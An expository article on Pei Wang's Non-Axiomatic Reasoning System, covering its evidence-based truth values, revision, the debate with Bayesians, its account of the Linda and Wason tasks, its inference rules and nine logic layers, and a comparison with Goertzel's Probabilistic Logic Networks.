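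The definition explains what a truth value means, but NARS doesn't usually obtain one by counting. A user can enter a belief with a truth value attached, or the system can derive a belief and its truth value from other beliefs. If w = 9, the system treats the statement as if it had checked nine clear cases, whether or not it has. NARS also handles ignorance better than the idealized system, which treats any link it cannot derive as false. In NARS, if nothing is known about whether orcas are fish, orcas provide no evidence either way.

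Wang points out that this definition deals naturally with a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is an instance of the second statement, so it seems to confirm the first, even though shoes seem irrelevant to the color of ravens. In NAL, a white shoe is neither a raven nor a property of black things, so it provides no evidence about ravens. The two statements have the same negative evidence, such as a white raven, but different positive evidence.

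The definition counts every term equally, which is a weakness. Gills matter more than fins for deciding whether something is a fish, but each counts once. The result also depends on how the system divides up its experience. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang 2013), a conference paper first published in 1993, gives an example in which NARS learns that about 90 percent of doves and about 90 percent of swans fly, and that no penguins do. From these three groups it concludes that birds fly with a frequency of 0.6. If the same information about the same penguins had arrived under the names of six species, with the same confidence for each, the frequency would have been about 0.23.

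### Frequency, confidence and expectation

The amounts of evidence contain everything the system needs to know about a statement's uncertainty, but they have no upper limit and are awkward to compare. NARS therefore converts them into two numbers between 0 and 1, which together make up the truth value:

frequency: f = w+ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence increases with the total amount of evidence, positive or negative. One black crow and ten thousand black crows both give "crows are black" a frequency of 1, but if k is 1, the confidence is 0.5 with one crow and 0.9999 with ten thousand.

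Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, explains how he chose the formula for confidence. He wants a number that is 0 without evidence, rises with every new piece and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. Many functions meet these requirements. The ratio of past evidence to all the evidence the system will ever have would always be 0, because there is no limit to future evidence. Wang therefore looks only at the near future, which he defines as the time until k more units of evidence arrive. Confidence is the amount of evidence the system has now divided by the amount it will have then.

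The same idea gives a range for the frequency. If the next k units of evidence are all negative, the frequency falls to w+ / (w + k), and if they are all positive, it rises to (w+ + k) / (w + k). The frequency must stay between these limits in the near future. The width of this interval is 1 − c, which Wang calls ignorance.

For decisions, NARS also needs a single number, the expectation:

e = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

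A statement's expectation estimates how likely the next test is to confirm the statement. The formula pulls the frequency toward 0.5, more strongly when there is less evidence. The result is always the midpoint of the frequency interval.

Suppose three of the first four cases support a statement and the next six all do. With k = 1, the numbers are:

| | After 4 cases | After 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
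| Positive and total evidence | 3 of 4 | 9 of 10 |
| Frequency | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Confidence | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| Interval | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Expectation | 0.7 | 0.86 |

The second interval lies entirely above the first. The two are consistent because the first covered only the next case, and six have arrived. Unlike a statistical confidence interval, which estimates where a true value probably lies, Wang's interval does not estimate a true value or the long-run frequency.

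An interval can also represent an everyday word for a degree of certainty. In his 2010 specification of NAL, Wang suggests that N such words can divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections. On a five-word scale of "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "usually" and "always", "usually" covers 0.6 to 0.8. A user who tells NARS that birds usually fly therefore gives it the same truth value as one who reports seeing three out of four birds fly.

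Wang calls k a "personality parameter" because it determines how cautious the system is and has no single best value. For example, suppose a new mechanic has fixed both of the cars she has worked on, and an older one has fixed 90 out of 100. With k = 1, their expectations are 0.83 and 0.90, so NARS ranks the older mechanic higher. Lowering k to 0.1 raises the newcomer's expectation to 0.98 and leaves the older mechanic's at about 0.90, which reverses the ranking. The 1993 version of the system used k = 2, while Wang's later papers usually use 1.

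Confidence never reaches 1 for anything learned from experience. In his 2001 paper, Wang reserves that value for definitions and mathematical conventions, which evidence cannot revise.

### Revision and double counting

When NARS has two separate bodies of evidence about the same statement, the revision rule adds them together:

w+ = w1+ + w2+

w = w1 + w2

A system that stores only frequencies and confidences can recover the amounts of evidence from w = kc / (1 − c) and w+ = fw. In the example above, the first four cases have the truth value (0.75, 0.8), and the six later ones have (1, 0.86). Revision combines them into (0.9, 0.91), the same value the system would have reached by seeing all ten cases together. Old and new evidence count equally, so the order makes no difference. A single penguin cannot refute "birds fly", but it lowers the frequency, and the drop is smaller the more evidence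 the system already has.

Revision always raises confidence, even when the two sources disagree. Suppose one inspector finds that all ten valves he tested work, and another finds that all ten of hers are broken. Each report has a confidence of 0.91. Combining them gives a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.95. NARS now has more evidence about valves in general, but most people would suspect that the inspectors had visited different factories or that one of them was using a faulty gauge. The combined truth value doesn't show the conflict, because it is the same as for twenty valves from one factory, half of which work. To detect the conflict, NARS would have to compare the two original beliefs, which it keeps after revision if it has room.

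A system that adds up evidence must avoid counting the same evidence twice. The computer scientist Judea Pearl warned about loops in which belief A supports belief B, which then supports A. Each pass would strengthen both beliefs without any new evidence. To prevent this, NARS gives each input sentence a serial number, and every belief carries a stamp that lists the serial numbers of the inputs it came from. A derived belief combines the stamps of its premises. Revision may pool two beliefs only if their stamps have no number in common. If the stamps overlap, NARS keeps the belief with the higher confidence as its answer.

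This is a compromise. Two beliefs that each rest on ten inputs might share just one, and NARS would then ignore nine pieces of evidence on one side. Subtracting the overlap would be better, but that requires a record of how much each input contributed, and a system with limited storage can't keep such records for everything. Limited storage is also why stamps have a maximum length. When a belief depends on more inputs than fit, the system drops some from the stamp and may later count them again. Wang regards this as inevitable and observes that people don't remember exactly where their opinions came from either.

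Stamps also track only what happens inside the system. If two neighbors tell NARS that a bridge is closed, their reports get different numbers, even if both heard it on the same radio program. NARS can discount the second report only if it has learned something about the neighbors' sources.

### The dispute with Bayesians

Bayesians have a standard way to learn a proportion from examples, and its results look much like Wang's. Let p be the unknown share of robins that fly. Instead of picking one value, a Bayesian spreads belief over all values from 0 to 1, often in the form of a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, fix the shape of the curve, whose height is proportional to

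p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

and whose mean is a / (a + b). Each flying robin adds 1 to a, and each flightless one adds 1 to b.

Now set a = w+ + k/2 and b = (w − w+) + k/2. The mean is

(w+ + k/2) / (w + k)

which is exactly Wang's expectation e. For three supporting cases out of four with k = 1, the curve has a = 3.5 and b = 1.5, so its mean is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. Before any evidence arrives, both parameters are k/2, so k plays the role of the prior. With k = 2 the initial curve is flat, and the expectation is the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace's rule for predicting the next case.

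Wang acknowledges the match in his 2001 paper, where he compares his formula with the Beta distribution and with a similar formula by Carnap. He also shows that his interval has the same form as the lower and upper probabilities in the statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, provided the event has a constant unknown chance and the observations are independent. In such cases, he says, his system and Walley's lead to the same decisions.

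Wang denies that these numbers are probabilities. His best-known statement of this view is *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004), where he blames the dispute on a confusion between two kinds of condition. He works through the argument in detail in his 1993 paper.

A Bayesian program starts with prior probabilities that reflect all kinds of background knowledge, such as surveys, expert estimates and facts about things the program has no name for. Wang calls this knowledge the implicit condition. The program then learns by Bayesian updating, also known as conditioning, in which the evidence is an explicit condition and has to meet much stricter requirements. The program must already have a proposition for the evidence, have given it a probability above zero, and learn it with certainty.

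For example, programmers could use a survey showing that 70 percent of patients recover within a week to set a medical program's prior probabilities. If the survey comes out a month after the priors are set, the program can't condition on it unless somebody foresaw it and included a proposition about its result. Jeffrey's rule, a generalization of conditioning, lets the program change the probability of recovery to 0.7 directly, but this overwrites the old value. If the old value was 0.9 and came from a much larger survey, that survey no longer affects the probability. Wang calls this updating, as opposed to revision, which would combine the evidence from both surveys.

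A single probability doesn't contain enough information for revision. A probability of 0.5 might mean that the program knows nothing, or that it has seen a thousand cases that split evenly. One more case should change the estimate a lot in the first situation and hardly at all in the second.

This is a good argument against attaching one number to each statement, but most Bayesians would learn a proportion with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters whose sum shows how much evidence there is. To combine the surveys, a Bayesian would add up the patients, just as NARS would. Wang replied to such proposals in 1993 that a standard deviation cannot measure confidence, because it is 0 whenever every test gives the same result, however many tests there are. That is true of the standard deviation of the results, but the standard deviation of a Bayesian's beliefs about p does shrink. With k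 = 1, it is 0.25 after one success and 0.06 after ten.

The argument's point about openness is stronger. To use a Beta distribution, someone has to decide which proportion to estimate and which observations are samples of it. If a report introduces a new disease, there is no distribution to update. A Bayesian can add one, but conditioning doesn't determine how, and the program's other probabilities may have to change too. NARS can simply accept the new term.

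Wang gives further reasons in his 2001 paper. A curve over possible values of p suggests that p has a true value, whereas a frequency in NARS may never converge. Each NARS belief has its own body of evidence, so the beliefs together don't form one consistent probability distribution. Frequency also includes evidence from properties, while the probability that an S is a P normally depends only on how many instances they share.

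Some of these differences are smaller than they sound. NARS has no frequency for a statement it has no evidence about, but if it has to bet, it uses an expectation of 0.5, and k determines how quickly evidence moves the expectation away from that value. A Bayesian could fairly call this a prior. Wang can reply that k is one setting for the whole system and contains no information about robins or diseases in particular.

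### Coherence

Bayesians also make the positive argument that anyone who departs from probability theory will be inconsistent. According to Norton (2011), the attraction is that people who form and update their beliefs by the probability calculus will not contradict themselves in their judgments of evidence. Two results support this view.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose NARS has an expectation of 0.4 for "it will rain tomorrow" and 0.5 for "it will rain and be windy tomorrow", and it treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay one dollar. A gambler buys a rain ticket from NARS for 40 cents and sells it a rain-and-wind ticket for 50 cents, which leaves NARS 10 cents down. If it rains and is windy, the two payouts cancel out, and if it stays dry, neither ticket pays, so NARS loses 10 cents in both cases. If it rains without wind, NARS loses another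 dollar. Only someone whose prices follow the rules of probability is safe from such schemes.

The physicist Richard Cox reached a similar conclusion without relying on bets. He assumed that a single real number measures how plausible a statement is, that these numbers respect ordinary logic, and that different ways of calculating a number give the same result. Under some technical conditions, the numbers must then be probabilities, possibly on a different scale. The physicist E. T. Jaynes based a general view of reasoning on this result. He holds in *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases.

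Wang has a fairly good answer to Cox. NARS describes the uncertainty of a statement with two numbers, so Cox's first assumption fails. Cox's last assumption also fails, because a system short of time cannot follow every line of reasoning to see whether the results agree.

The Dutch book argument is more awkward for Wang because he uses it himself. His 2001 paper describes expectation as the odds at which the system would bet, and he cites the risk of a sure loss to show that the expectations of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. The same risk seems to matter when the statements are "rain" and "rain and wind".

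He could reply that no system with limited resources can keep all its beliefs coherent. Checking even a moderately large set of probabilities for consistency can take an impractical amount of computation. Many Bayesians accept something like this. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *the trouble with bayes draft* describes Bayesianism as an answer to the question of how to reason if you were logically omniscient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* has a section on the problem of idealization.

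This excuses contradictions that NARS has no time to find, but not preferring "rain and wind" to "rain" when it is considering both, since comparing them takes one step. More time would not necessarily help, because evidence from properties can make its expectations violate probability theory however long it runs. If Wang says that these expectations measure how well a description fits, rather than give betting odds, he needs another number for when the system has to bet.

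### The Linda problem

In a famous test case for this question, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and was deeply concerned with discrimination. They asked people which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second option.

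Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They argue that people judge by representativeness, meaning how closely Linda resembles each description, and ignore the sizes of the groups.

Kilic and Wang (2015), in *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition*, list the Linda problem among several results that traditional standards of reasoning cannot explain and NARS can handle in a unified way. The paper is a one-paragraph abstract with no worked analysis, but the definition of evidence suggests how an analysis would go.

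Linda is one person, so nearly all the evidence about what kind of person she is comes from properties. Suppose NARS associates four properties with bank tellers, and Linda has one of them. The statement that she is a bank teller then has a frequency of 0.25 and an expectation of 0.3. Suppose NARS also associates four other properties with feminists, and Linda has them all. A feminist bank teller has all eight properties, and Linda has five of these. The statement that she is a feminist bank teller then has a frequency of 0.63 and an expectation of 0.61, so NARS would rank it above the statement that she is a bank teller, as most people do.

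This is close to Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation. In his 1994 paper, Wang mentions representativeness as one of the things that intension captures. He adds a precise way to measure it and claims that using it is rational. That claim is plausible if someone wants to know which description fits Linda better, but much less plausible if they want to know which statement is more likely to be true, and the experimenters asked about probability.

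The analysis also doesn't predict that NARS will always answer this way. A rule from a higher layer of NAL can combine "Linda is a bank teller" with "Linda is a feminist" by multiplying their frequencies, which gives 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, no higher than the frequency for "bank teller" alone. The system could reach either result, depending on which beliefs it processes first. To explain the human answers, Kilic and Wang would have to show why people usually compare properties, and why they make fewer mistakes when asked how many of a hundred women like Linda fit each description. NARS might handle the second question differently because its wording directs attention to instances, but that explanation needs an assumption about attention that isn't part of the theory of truth.

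One simpler explanation is that some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, since the other option mentions feminism. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* discusses many experiments designed to separate such misreadings from errors of reasoning.

### Wason's four cards

Kilic and Wang make the same claim about the Wason selection task. In one version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

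The correct answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number can break the rule. People usually choose A and 4, or A alone. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that more than 90 percent of the psychologist Peter Wason's subjects got it wrong.

Wason judged the answers by the philosopher Karl Popper's standard, which says that a test of a general claim should try to refute it. NARS treats a general claim as a summary of positive and negative evidence, so a card can be worth checking if it could provide either kind.

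| Card | What the other side could show | Evidence about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Even number | Positive |
| A | Odd number | Negative |
| K | Any number | None |
| 4 | Vowel | Positive |
| 4 | Consonant | None |
| 7 | Vowel | Negative |
| 7 | Consonant | None |

Only the K card is useless. Turning over the 4 is a reasonable way to look for positive evidence, even though nothing on its other side could refute the rule. If people treat the rule as they would treat "birds fly", their choice makes more sense than Wason thought.

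But the table gives no reason to prefer 4 to 7. Each card provides one piece of evidence if there is a vowel on the back and none otherwise. NAL therefore permits the usual answer without explaining why people so often leave out the 7. Wang's assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources also seems out of place here, because the rule covers only four cards and anyone who understands it has enough knowledge and time to find the perfect solution. By his own account, classical logic is the right tool for such a problem. Wang would have to say that people bring habits to the task from ordinary life, where rules have exceptions and nobody can check every case.

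A Bayesian explanation does better here. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater start from the observation that most categories in everyday rules are rare. Most things are neither ravens nor black, for example. Suppose that 10 percent of the cards in a large pack have vowels and 20 percent have even numbers. If the rule is true, half of the even cards and none of the odd cards have a vowel on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, a tenth of each do. On average, we therefore learn more by turning over an even card than an odd one, which predicts that people will choose 4 more often than 7, as they do.

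NARS could produce the same preference if it chose the card most likely to provide evidence. A system that already half believed the rule would expect a vowel behind the 4 more often than behind the 7. This explanation would need a rule for deciding what to investigate, which truth values alone don't supply. It would also be one of many, since *a summary of 16 theories of the selection task* already compared sixteen.

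In the familiar version with a legal drinking age, people are asked to find anyone who is breaking the law, and they correctly check the beer drinker's age and the sixteen-year-old's drink. An underage drinker is not evidence that the law is false, so the table above doesn't apply, and Kilic and Wang would need a separate explanation for why people do so much better on this version.

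## The rules of inference and the nine layers of the logic

A truth value summarizes the evidence for one statement. NARS derives a new statement from two others using rules that determine the conclusion and how much evidence the premises give it. Most rules in Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) take two premises that share a term, and the position of that term determines which rule applies.

### Where the shared term stands

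In the table below, M is the shared term, and the conclusion is always S → P.

| Rule | First premise | Second premise | Position of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M → P | S → M | Between S and P |
| Induction | M → P | M → S | Subject of both premises |
| Abduction | P → M | S → M | Predicate of both premises |
| Exemplification | P → M | M → S | Between P and S |

Exemplification uses the premises of a deduction but draws the conclusion in the opposite direction. From "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", deduction gives "robins are animals", and exemplification gives "animals are robins". The second conclusion has a little positive evidence because some animals are robins, even though most are not.

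Induction and abduction also work in both directions. The premises "robins are flyers" and "robins are birds" support "birds are flyers" and "flyers are birds" equally well.

### From Inheritance Logic to degrees

Wang designs each rule first for Inheritance Logic (IL), the idealized true-or-false logic that he also uses to define evidence. IL defines inheritance as reflexive, so every term inherits from itself, and transitive, so S → M and M → P together yield S → P. Deduction, which relies on transitivity, is the only way to derive new statements in IL.

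In his 2025 introduction, Wang explains that IL provides boundary conditions for NAL. "True" in IL corresponds to a frequency and confidence of 1 in NAL, and the functions for uncertain premises must give sensible results at these extremes.

In his 2010 specification, Wang describes the usual procedure for finding a truth function:

1. Decide what the conclusion's values should be when all the premises' values are 0 or 1.
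2. Find a combination of "and", "or" and "not" that produces these results.
3. Extend the three operators to all numbers between 0 and 1: not(x) = 1 − x, and(x, y) = xy, or(x, y) = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).
4. If the result is an amount of evidence, convert it into frequency and confidence.

The operators in step 3 are those of probability theory for independent events. Wang uses them because, when two premises have separate evidence, their four numbers are independent in the sense that knowing three of them puts no limits on the fourth.

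For deduction, the boundary conditions come from transitivity, which guarantees the conclusion only when both premises are completely true. The frequency is therefore "f1 and f2", and the confidence is "f1 and f2 and c1 and c2". If either frequency is 0, so is the confidence, and the system learns nothing. This is reasonable in IL, where "birds are swimmers" is false because some birds don't swim, even though penguins are birds that do.

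For induction, the definition of evidence determines the boundary conditions. Robins are relevant to "birds are flyers" only if they are birds, and they count as positive evidence if they also fly. The total evidence w is therefore "f2 and c1 and c2", where f2 is the frequency of "robins are birds". Abduction is symmetric to induction, with a shared property instead of a shared instance.

| Rule | Frequency | Confidence |
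|---|---|---|
| Deduction | f1f2 | f1f2c1c2 |
| Induction | f1 | w / (w + k), where w = f2c1c2 |
| Abduction | f2 | w / (w + k), where w = f1c1c2 |
| Exemplification | 1 | w / (w + k), where w = f1f2c1c2 |

The subscripts refer to the first and second premises in the earlier table. *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, written sixteen years after the specification, gives the same deduction function.

Wang calls deduction a strong rule because its confidence can approach 1. The other three are weak rules. Their conclusions rest on a single shared term, so w cannot exceed 1 and the confidence cannot exceed 1 / (1 + k). With the usual k = 1, this limit is 0.5. With k = 2 it is 0.33, so the system relies less on induction relative to deduction. The limit applies however certain the premises are. Ten thousand flying robins can make "robins are flyers" almost certain, but they provide at most one unit of evidence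 that birds fly.

The conversion rule, which turns P → S into S → P, has the same ceiling. Although the two statements have the same positive evidence, Wang doesn't copy it across, because that would turn a certain "robins are birds" into an equally certain "birds are robins". The rule gives the conclusion a frequency of 1 and evidence of f0c0, where f0 and c0 are the premise's frequency and confidence. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* questions whether the converted statement still expresses inheritance. It doesn't if it is read as a claim that birds are a kind of robin, but NAL can treat it as a very weak hypothesis that other evidence will soon outweigh.

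### How weak conclusions grow stronger

Suppose every premise has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and k = 1. A deduction from two premises has a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) reports this result from a running program that learned that robins are birds and birds are animals, and was then asked whether robins are animals.

An induction from equally good premises has w = 0.81 and a confidence of 0.81 / 1.81, or about 0.45. If a second, independent induction supports the same conclusion, the revision rule adds their evidence, which gives w = 1.62 and a confidence of about 0.62.

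| Independent inductions | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 4.86 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 9.72 | 0.91 |

Six inductions combined give a higher confidence than one deduction, and twelve give a higher confidence than a premise. Each further premise in a deduction multiplies the confidence by 0.9, so a chain of eight premises has a confidence of 0.43, slightly below that of a single induction. If the premises also have frequencies of 0.9, a chain of only three has a confidence of 0.43.

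A generalization in NAL can therefore reach high confidence without following from a strong rule, as long as its support comes from many separate sources. Repeating the same induction adds no support, because the stamps that record each belief's inputs would overlap.

In his 1994 paper, Wang works through an example with doves, swans and penguins, where each input has a confidence of 0.8. The question is whether birds are swimmers. The evidence from swans gives a "yes" with a confidence of 0.39, and penguins raise the confidence to 0.56. Doves, which don't swim, then lower the frequency to about 0.66 and raise the confidence to the same value. With less time, the system would have stopped after swans and answered that birds are swimmers.

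The same example shows why weak abduction is useful. In IL, if all birds are flyers and penguins are not, then penguins cannot be birds. In NAL, the penguins' inability to fly is one small piece of negative evidence, which lowers the frequency of "penguins are birds" from 1 to 0.86. The system still treats penguins as birds, though less typical ones than swans. But NAL draws the same weak conclusion when the general rule has no exceptions and a firm "no" would be correct.

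### Working backward from a question

NARS also uses the rules in reverse. If it cannot answer a question directly, it combines the question with a belief to form another question whose answer would let it answer the first. For example, "are robins animals?" and the belief that robins are birds produce "are birds animals?". If the system finds that birds are animals, it can deduce that robins are animals.

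When NARS finds several answers that concern the same statement, it chooses the one with the highest confidence. When the answers name different terms, as in reply to "what is a bird?", it chooses the one with the highest expectation, an estimate that combines frequency and confidence. Under the specification, a system with limited resources should also prefer simpler answers.

### The nine layers

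The Narsese described so far can express only inheritance between simple terms. Wang extends it in layers, each adding new kinds of sentence and the rules for using them. His 2010 specification has eight layers. Brady lists nine, following Wang's 2013 book, which gives self-monitoring its own layer.

| Layer | What it adds | Example in Narsese | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAL-1 | Inheritance | robin → bird | Robins are birds |
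| NAL-2 | Similarity and sets | boat ↔ ship | Boats are similar to ships |
| NAL-3 | Compound terms | penguin → (bird ∩ swimmer) | Penguins are swimming birds |
| NAL-4 | Relations | (water × salt) → dissolve | Water dissolves salt |
| NAL-5 | Implication | ({Tweety} → penguin) ⇒ ({Tweety} → swimmer) | If Tweety is a penguin, Tweety swims |
| NAL-6 | Variables | (#x → raven) ⇒ (#x → [black]) | If something is a raven, it is black |
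| NAL-7 | Time | lightning /⇒ thunder | Thunder follows lightning |
| NAL-8 | Operations and goals | (see-food , ⇑grab) /⇒ have-food | Seeing food and then grabbing leads to having food |
| NAL-9 | Self-monitoring | {SELF} → [busy] | The system is busy |

A complete sentence also has a punctuation mark, which is a full stop for a judgment, a question mark for a question, and an exclamation mark for a goal. Judgments and goals carry a pair of numbers, so a user might enter the judgment "robin → bird. ⟨1, 0.9⟩".

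**Similarity and sets (NAL-2).** Two terms are similar to the extent that each inherits from the other. Similarity allows a strong rule of analogy. If boats are similar to ships with truth value ⟨0.8, 0.9⟩ and ships float with truth value ⟨1, 0.9⟩, then boats float with truth value ⟨0.8, 0.65⟩.

The layer also introduces braces for an individual, such as {Tweety}, and square brackets for a property, such as [black]. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* objects that this brings back a distinction between individuals and predicates that Wang criticized in predicate logic. It also points out that a named piece of music can have arrangements, performances and recordings under it, so it isn't obvious what counts as an individual. The specification partly resolves this, because nothing can be more specific than {Eroica}, while the plain term "Eroica" can still have kinds below it. But the user must decide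 which of the two to write.

**Compound terms (NAL-3).** Intersections and differences combine existing terms, and their truth functions take account of how much each premise matters to the conclusion. If a system believes with confidence 0.9 that whales are not fish, and with confidence of only 0.5 that whales swim, it concludes with confidence 0.9 that whales are not swimming fish, because not being a fish is enough to rule that out.

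**Relations (NAL-4).** In "(water × salt) → dissolve", the term "water" is inside a compound, where the basic rules cannot reach it. NAL-4 therefore lets the system rewrite the sentence:

water → (dissolve ⊥ salt)

This means that water is one of the things that dissolve salt. "Water" is now the subject, so the system can combine the sentence with "water is a liquid" and guess by induction that liquids dissolve salt. A similar rewriting makes "salt" the subject.

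**Implication (NAL-5).** From this layer on, a statement can serve as a term in another statement, which also lets Narsese represent what somebody believes or knows. "A ⇒ C" means C can be derived from A. Wang carries over the earlier rules by treating implication between statements like inheritance between terms. A statement's sufficient and necessary conditions correspond to a term's extension and intension, respectively. Deduction, induction and abduction use the same truth functions as in NAL-1.

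Suppose "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is not wet" both have a confidence of 0.9, and the first statement has had no exceptions so far. In classical logic, it follows with certainty that it didn't rain. NAL treats this inference as abduction, so the conclusion has a confidence of only 0.45. Reversing the first statement into "if the street is not wet, it did not rain" doesn't help, because the contraposition rule transfers only negative evidence, and a statement without exceptions has no negative evidence to transfer.

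**Variables (NAL-6).** A variable such as #x stands for any term that fits. The evidence for the sentence about ravens in the table comes only from things that are ravens, whereas the evidence for "raven → [black]" also comes from shared properties. A system can therefore use variables to separate the two kinds of evidence. Another kind of variable stands for some unspecified term, as in "some swan is black".

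Basic deduction cannot conclude that robins are not fish from "robins are birds" and "birds are not fish", but variables and negation from NAL-5 together make this possible. "If something is a bird, it is a fish" with a frequency of 0 is equivalent to "if something is a bird, it is not a fish" with a frequency of 1. Applying the second statement to robins gives the conclusion that they are not fish, with a confidence of 0.81.

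**Time (NAL-7).** This layer adds implications in which one event comes before another or both happen together. When thunder follows lightning, the induction rule gives weak support to "lightning /⇒ thunder", and repeated observations strengthen that support.

Beliefs about particular moments lose confidence when the system applies them to other moments. In the 2010 specification, Wang multiplies the confidence by

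d = 1 − |t1 − t2| / (|t − t1| + |t − t2|)

where t1 is the original moment, t2 is the new one, and t is the time of the judgment. If the system saw an open door at time 10 and at time 20 wonders whether it was open at time 12, its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.8. But if t2 is the present or the future, d is 0, so having just seen the open door gives the system no confidence that it is still open. It would have to generalize to "the door is open" without a time, which has a confidence of 0.47. This seems too cautious for a system that has to act in real time.

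**Operations and goals (NAL-8).** An operation, marked ⇑, is an event that the system can bring about itself. Its meaning includes what the system believes about it and what it does to the machine's body or surroundings. The example in the table comes from a program by Brady. The system can run operations in sequence or in parallel, make them conditional and repeat them, which gives Narsese the power of a general-purpose programming language.

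**Self-monitoring (NAL-9).** The last layer needs no new grammar or rules. It adds sensors and operations directed at the system's own reasoning, which let the system, for instance, register how busy it is or pay attention to a particular concept. These supplement the ordinary control mechanism, which keeps running. Wang infers that such a system "will have consciousness", because other systems could know its internal experience only in part. This shows at most that some of its information would be private, not that having the information would feel like anything.

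According to Wang, layers 2 to 4 adapt ideas from set theory, layers 5 and 6 take functions from propositional and predicate logic, and layers 7 to 9 borrow from logic programming. This expressive power makes the notation, Narsese, dense. Brady considers it a barrier to newcomers, so he wrote DriftScript, a language that translates English keywords into Narsese. In fifteen sample programs, Narsese used 20 different symbols and DriftScript used 8, although the DriftScript versions were about two thirds longer. These counts don't measure how well people understand the notation.

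### Probabilistic Logic Networks

The closest relative of NAL is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues developed to keep key features of NARS in a framework compatible with probability theory. PLN also attaches two numbers to a statement, a strength and a confidence, but its strength is an estimated probability.

The main difference is that PLN also gives every term a probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen object falls under it. PLN's standard deduction formula, for A → B and B → C, is

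s_AC = s_AB s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B s_BC) / (1 − s_B)

Here s_B and s_C are the probabilities of the terms, and the other strengths are those of the statements linking the terms. The first part covers the As that are Bs. The second covers the remaining As, on the assumption that they are Cs as often as everything else outside B. For induction, PLN reverses one premise with Bayes' rule and then applies deduction.

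Suppose all robins are birds and all robins fly. Suppose also that 10 percent of animals are birds, 20 percent of animals fly, and 1 percent of birds are robins. From these premises, PLN calculates that about 21 percent of birds fly, because it treats the other 99 percent of birds like animals in general. NARS does not use the percentages, and derives "birds fly" with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of at most 0.5.

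NARS happens to make the better guess here, since birds resemble one another more than they resemble other animals. But if the question were whether birds have red breasts, PLN would do better. Term probabilities keep a system from generalizing too much from a small group, but they are hard to obtain and depend on context. Goertzel notes that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life and much less probable in cosmic physics.

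In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (December 2024), Goertzel argues that when the term probabilities are highly uncertain, the parts of PLN's formulas that depend on them matter little, so a conclusion's strength and confidence are each roughly the product of the premises' values. He compares strength times confidence in PLN with frequency times confidence in NARS, and calls this product the "power" of a conclusion. His evidence is this heuristic simplification and three examples worked by hand. He leaves simulations to future work.

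The examples use the deduction function from Wang's 1994 paper and k = 0.5. The last column below repeats them with the functions in the 2010 specification and k = 1.

| Rule | PLN | NARS in Goertzel's examples | NARS with the 2010 functions, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

The deduction results match exactly only with the older function. With the newer one, NARS and the simplified PLN both give a strength of 0.42, but NARS assigns it lower confidence. For induction, the powers are equal only when w + k = 1. Goertzel's premises have w = 0.504, so k = 0.5 gives an almost perfect match that other premises would not give. With k = 1, the power in NARS is always lower, by up to half.

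Goertzel also tries another PLN deduction formula, which represents concepts as spheres in a space of features, and finds a lower power of 0.232. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because he uses a simplification that holds only when the two strengths add to 1 or less, and here they add to 1.3. The full formula gives 0.302 again.

The paper therefore makes a good case that the two systems respond to their premises in similar ways when term probabilities are unknown, but a weaker case that their numbers agree. When the probabilities are well known, Goertzel expects individual rules to give "extremely different" results.

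### Are the truth functions arbitrary?

One could object that Wang chose these functions because they looked reasonable and did not derive them from a single principle. He partly concedes this in the specification. When several Boolean functions meet the boundary conditions, he usually picks the simplest one that has an intuitive justification.

Multiplying the values and taking the smallest one both extend "and" in a way that satisfies the boundary conditions, but they give different results. If every premise in a chain of deductions has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, taking the smallest value keeps the confidence at 0.9 however long the chain becomes, whereas multiplication lowers it at each step. Multiplication is more plausible, since each uncertain step adds a way to go wrong.

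The history of the deduction function illustrates the problem. Wang's 1994 version was

f = f1f2 / (f1 + f2 − f1f2)

c = (f1 + f2 − f1f2)c1c2

The old function gives the same result as the current one when the premises are completely true. But suppose a system believes that bats are not birds and that birds fly, both with a confidence of 0.9. With the old function, it concludes that bats don't fly, with a confidence of 0.81. With the current one, the confidence is 0, so it draws no conclusion, which is better. Wang based both versions on the transitivity of inheritance, so transitivity alone did not determine the function.

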